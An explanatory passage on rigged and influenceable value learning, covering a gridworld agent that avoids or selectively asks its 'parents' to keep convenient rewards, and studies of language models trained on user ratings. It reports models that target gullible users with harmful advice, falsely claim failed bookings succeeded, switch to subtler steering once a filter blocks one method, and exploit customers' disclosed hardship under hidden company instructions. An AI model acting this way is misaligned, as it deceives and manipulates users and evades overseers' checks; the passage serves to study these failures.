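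The agent also chooses its informant, as the AI with a hundred Harrys and one Gertrude does. This does little harm here because the parent who gives the convenient answer is also the one Armstrong and colleagues count as right. They didn't train an agent with the answers swapped, but if the father said "banker" and the mother said "doctor", the standard agent would ask the father, take the money and score 9.7 by its own values. Judged by the mother's answer, it would score −0.3, when it could have scored 0.9.

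### Taking the money without asking

If both parents always say "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9. The standard agent scores at most 0.7 if it asks, because even the nearer parent adds two moves. If it takes the money without asking, it scores half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, which is 4.9, so it avoids both parents. By the values either parent would have given it, it gains nothing and loses 0.1.

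This is the sophisticated version of cake or death. The agent would have avoided its parents even if the banker reward had been less than ten times the doctor reward. Silence is worth half the banker reward minus 0.1, so any banker reward above 1.6 would have been enough. This threshold is lower than the factor of two for cake and death because asking takes extra moves on the grid.

The original agent refuses because it can predict the programmer's answer. The trained agent has no model of its parents, only a table of average rewards. It refuses because, after enough visits, its estimates for the moves that lead to a parent are lower than its estimate for going north. Someone who inspected it for a component that forecasts answers would not find one.

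### Asking the nearer parent

In the third row of the table, the parents answer independently. This case is unriggable but influenceable, because the agent can't make one career more likely, but its choice of parent can still change the answer it gets.

The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It reaches him and then one of the objects in three moves, so it scores 9.7 or 0.7, averaging 5.2. The counterfactual agent needs the mother's answer, so it takes five moves and averages 5.0.

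Judged by the mother's answer, the standard agent averages only 2.45. Half the time the parents agree, and it averages 5.2. The other half, it takes the wrong object and scores −0.3. It saves 0.2 points of walking but gives up more than half the reward the counterfactual agent gets.

The agent would even have done better by asking nobody. Taking the money immediately scores 9.9 when the mother would have said "banker" and −0.1 when she would have said "doctor", an average of 4.9. The father's answer is no evidence of what the mother would say, so by her standard the agent gave up reward for a random answer and then acted on it.

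In cake-or-death terms, this agent believes whichever of two strangers it asks. It chooses which one to ask based on distance, unlike the AI that picks a guard at random.

The counterfactual agent gains only 0.1 points by asking. The mother's answer is worth 0.5 points, because half the time it lets the agent earn 1 as a doctor instead of nothing, but the walk to her takes away 0.4. If she stood one square farther away, the agent would score 4.8 by asking and 4.9 by taking the money, so it too would stop asking. An observer couldn't tell just from an agent's refusal to ask whether it was protecting convenient values or had decided that the answer wasn't worth the walk.

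### Parents who always agree

When the parents always agree and the agent can't predict their answer, both agents learn to ask the father and average 5.2. This case corresponds to the corrected calculation for cake or death with an unpredictable answer. Asking is worth 5.2 and not asking is worth 4.9, so the standard agent has an ordinary reason to ask.

This good result depends on the parents really agreeing. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* worried about agents whose designers assume the agent can't influence the reward function when the environment plainly lets it do so. The commenter had looked for a toy example that would make the danger clear but hadn't found one.

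Suppose designers train either agent on the grid with parents who always agree, then use it without further training where the parents answer independently. The agent will keep asking the father, and its average score, measured by the mother's answer, will fall from 5.2 to 2.45. Its learning process was uninfluenceable under its training assumptions, which no longer hold.

### When the better score belongs to the worse agent

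In these experiments, a rising score is a poor guide to how well training worked, though designers usually rely on it. When both parents say "doctor", the standard agent reaches 4.9 by its own scoring and the counterfactual agent reaches only 0.9. When the parents answer independently, the standard agent reaches 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 5.0. Someone who compared the training curves would wrongly prefer the standard agent in both setups.

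The fault is visible in the curves only in the setup with the pointless trip, where it does the least damage. The standard agent gets 9.5 there and the counterfactual agent gets 9.9. To detect the more serious failures, the designer needs a separate measure of what the agent should have done. Armstrong and colleagues had one because they had stipulated that the mother was right.

### What a toy world can show

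The training shows that a very ordinary learning method finds the behaviour that scores best. Training wasn't needed to identify that behaviour, since every score in the table can be calculated from the layout with simple arithmetic. Nobody programmed the agent to avoid its parents or to seek out the convenient one, and it can do either without a plan or a concept of manipulation.

The experiment can't settle the dispute with the readers who blamed the learning rule for the whole problem, because Armstrong and colleagues built that rule into their 12-square grid. The standard agent's values change only when it enters a parent's square. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* said it "feels wrong" that an agent should know how its own action will change its values. The agent can learn this on the grid because the designers fixed how its actions affect its values. Researchers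 would have to study a more realistic method of learning values to find out whether it contains a similar rule, perhaps by accident.

The grid also leaves out most ways of steering the answer. The agent can choose a parent or avoid both, but it can't reword a question, wait until a parent is tired or offer a bribe. The results therefore apply to refusing to ask and choosing an informant, but they don't show that a trained agent would discover how to influence what an informant says.

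Restarting the episodes also makes the agent's task easier. Its values return to the half-and-half mixture each time, so it can ask its parents in early episodes, find the answers inconvenient and avoid asking later. A value learner that couldn't restart would be committed after its first answer, so it would have to predict that asking was inconvenient, which the trained agent didn't need to do.

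The counterfactual agent's task is also easy, because "the mother" is a square on a grid and it is always clear what she would have said. Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing the learning methods on common benchmark problems to see how general the difficulties are.

### Language models that learn whom to persuade

Companies can train language models on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up after a helpful reply. The model can then influence the rating, as the AI in the thought experiment could influence the programmer's answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

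The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated this with new conversations.

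In one setting, users discussed a personal problem with the model as they might with a therapist. Some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The rest rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from notes about their character and encourage the habit, while still advising everyone else appropriately.

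A description such as "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tried other clues. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this to tell them apart. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The researchers expected these proportions to depend on how common gameable users are, since a model that is unsure which kind of user it is talking to has to rely on the probability of each.

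The search for persuadable users is the closest these experiments come to an AI looking for Gertrude among a hundred Harrys. A chatbot can't choose who writes to it, so it behaves differently with different users, which makes the fault hard to find by sampling conversations. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

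#### Blocking one method

In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

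The rule banned one way of steering, but the model was still rewarded for steering and found another way, as the cake-or-death agent does when its designers forbid bribery but not threats. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data wasn't dependable either. In the therapy setting, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data.

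These results are from 2024, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. No real people took part, and parts of the setup were artificial, such as the tool that never worked. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, and didn't claim to measure how often it does. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which tested real people and found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead their raters about whether an answer is correct.

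#### A fixed target instead of uncertain values

Unlike Armstrong's agent, the language models hold no explicit probabilities over candidate values, and they don't use a user's rating to learn which of several goals to pursue. Training pushes them towards high ratings from start to finish, so they have no easier goal to acquire, whereas Armstrong's agent does. They are closer to the agent whose only aim is to make its teacher smile.

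Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe the behaviour as feedback "gaming" because the model exploits a flaw in how users reward it. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changing a user's preferences, though they accept that the mathematics could describe their results either way. The study is good evidence that optimisation can find people whose approval is easy to get, but it doesn't test how an agent behaves while it is uncertain about its own values, or whether a model would refuse to learn new ones.

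When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of any motive.

### Newer models and real participants

More recent work has tested stronger models, though without training them on feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied chat assistants that companies use to advise customers. For each of 540 everyday decisions, such as choosing between a refund and a travel voucher, they recorded which of two options a model recommended. They then told the model to promote the other option, in instructions hidden from the customer.

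Of the 15 models tested, 14 promoted the assigned option. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies promoting that option rose from 13.9% without the instruction to 54.1% with it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, whose share never exceeded 2.1% under any version of the instructions.

The researchers also checked whether models used customers' difficulties against them. Some messages said that money was extremely tight, and matching messages said that it wasn't an issue. In the open-source models, the instruction made replies more likely to use the customer's situation as a reason to comply, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it wasn't. The equivalent difference for customers who said they were anxious was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were, if anything, slightly safer than those who claimed to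 know a lot.

In this study the company supplies the goal, and nothing the customer says can change it. The results therefore show how readily models will use a weakness someone has disclosed, but they don't show a model learning to do so because it is rewarded. The exception suggests that developers can build a capable model that mostly declines to promote such a goal.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations about public policy, finance and health with real participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative methods separately from how much it changed what people believed and did. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 participants, in which a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded. An agent that followed Armstrong's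 decision rule would favour the methods most likely to get the answer it wanted, so a model that often manipulates people to little effect is probably doing so for some other reason.
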